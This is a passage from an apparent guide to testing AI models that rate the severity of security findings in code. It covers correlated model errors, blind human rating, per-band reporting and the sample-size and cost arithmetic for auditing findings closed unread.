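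A different developer's model may not be very independent either. Song cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more closely correlated. As models improve, a second one may become less useful as a check on the first.

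A team can check for this problem in its own code by recording who or what wrote each change, then comparing the reviewer's mean signed error on code from the same model, from other models and from people. The reference ratings have to come from people, because another model might share the mistake. SRLabs goes further and advises against using AI as the "owner of severity and impact", arguing that those decisions require knowledge of the whole system. That advice seems too strict for sorting a queue of findings but sensible for closing them.

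### An acceptance test

The team should choose the use, the costs and the pass mark before it sees any results. The test then has five steps:

1. **Collect findings.** Take them at random from the team's own codebases, including code that AI wrote, with about 100 in each severity band. If the reviewer gets 90 of 100 right in a band, the 95% interval is about 83% to 94%.
2. **Hide the ratings.** Remove the label, the score and any words such as "critical" from the title and description.
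3. **Have two people rate each finding separately.** Give them the same written rules and deployment facts. A third person settles disagreements, also without seeing the AI's label.
4. **Report each band separately.** An overall figure can hide a weak band, as the 88% agreement in Anthropic's comparison did for critical findings. Any overall figure from this sample should weight the bands by how common they are in practice.
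5. **Audit low-rated findings.** If the team wants to close them unread, it should check a separate random sample of 300.

The pass mark depends on the use:

| Use | Reference rating | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering a queue | Blind raters | The team reaches at least as many serious flaws as with a person's ordering |
| Blocking a change | Blind raters | Wrong decisions cost less than the limit, and less than blocking every change with a finding |
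| Setting a deadline | Maintainers | Maintainers move fewer than one in ten labels across the boundary between medium and high |
| Closing findings unread | Blind raters | No serious flaw among 300 low-rated findings |

The one-in-ten figure is a judgement, and a team that has someone check every label could accept a higher one. The figure of 300 comes from a calculation. If 1% of low-rated findings were serious, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none therefore supports a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

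Only a very good reviewer is likely to pass:

| True share of serious flaws | Chance of finding none in 300 |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

A reviewer with a true rate of 0.5% is well within the limit but would fail this audit more than three times in four. A team can allow one serious flaw, but then it has to audit 473 findings to support the same 1% limit. It must decide this in advance, because an audit that is extended after failing until it passes no longer supports that limit.

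Even a rate just below the 1% limit would leave almost 100 serious flaws among 10,000 findings closed unread. The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every serious flaw. If they recognise only 80%, a clean audit supports a limit of about 1.2%. An audit of one project also can't justify closing findings unread in another.

Auditors who know that all 300 findings are rated low may expect to find nothing. The team should therefore mix in some higher-rated findings, which don't count towards the 300.

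At $400 per finding, the audit costs $120,000. If it succeeds, closing a low-rated finding unread saves the $400 review but adds an expected loss of up to $200 (1% of $20,000), for a net saving of at least $200. The audit therefore pays for itself after about 600 more low-rated findings, so a team that gets only 50 a year is better off reading them.

The team has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Tenable says that replacing the model in its system takes a configuration change and an afternoon of re-benchmarking. An afternoon may be realistic for the main test, which can reuse the saved findings and their human ratings. The audit takes longer because it needs a fresh sample. A new model will give the low label to different findings, and the old sample can't show how many of those are serious. Until the fresh sample passes, people should go back to reading the low-rated findings.
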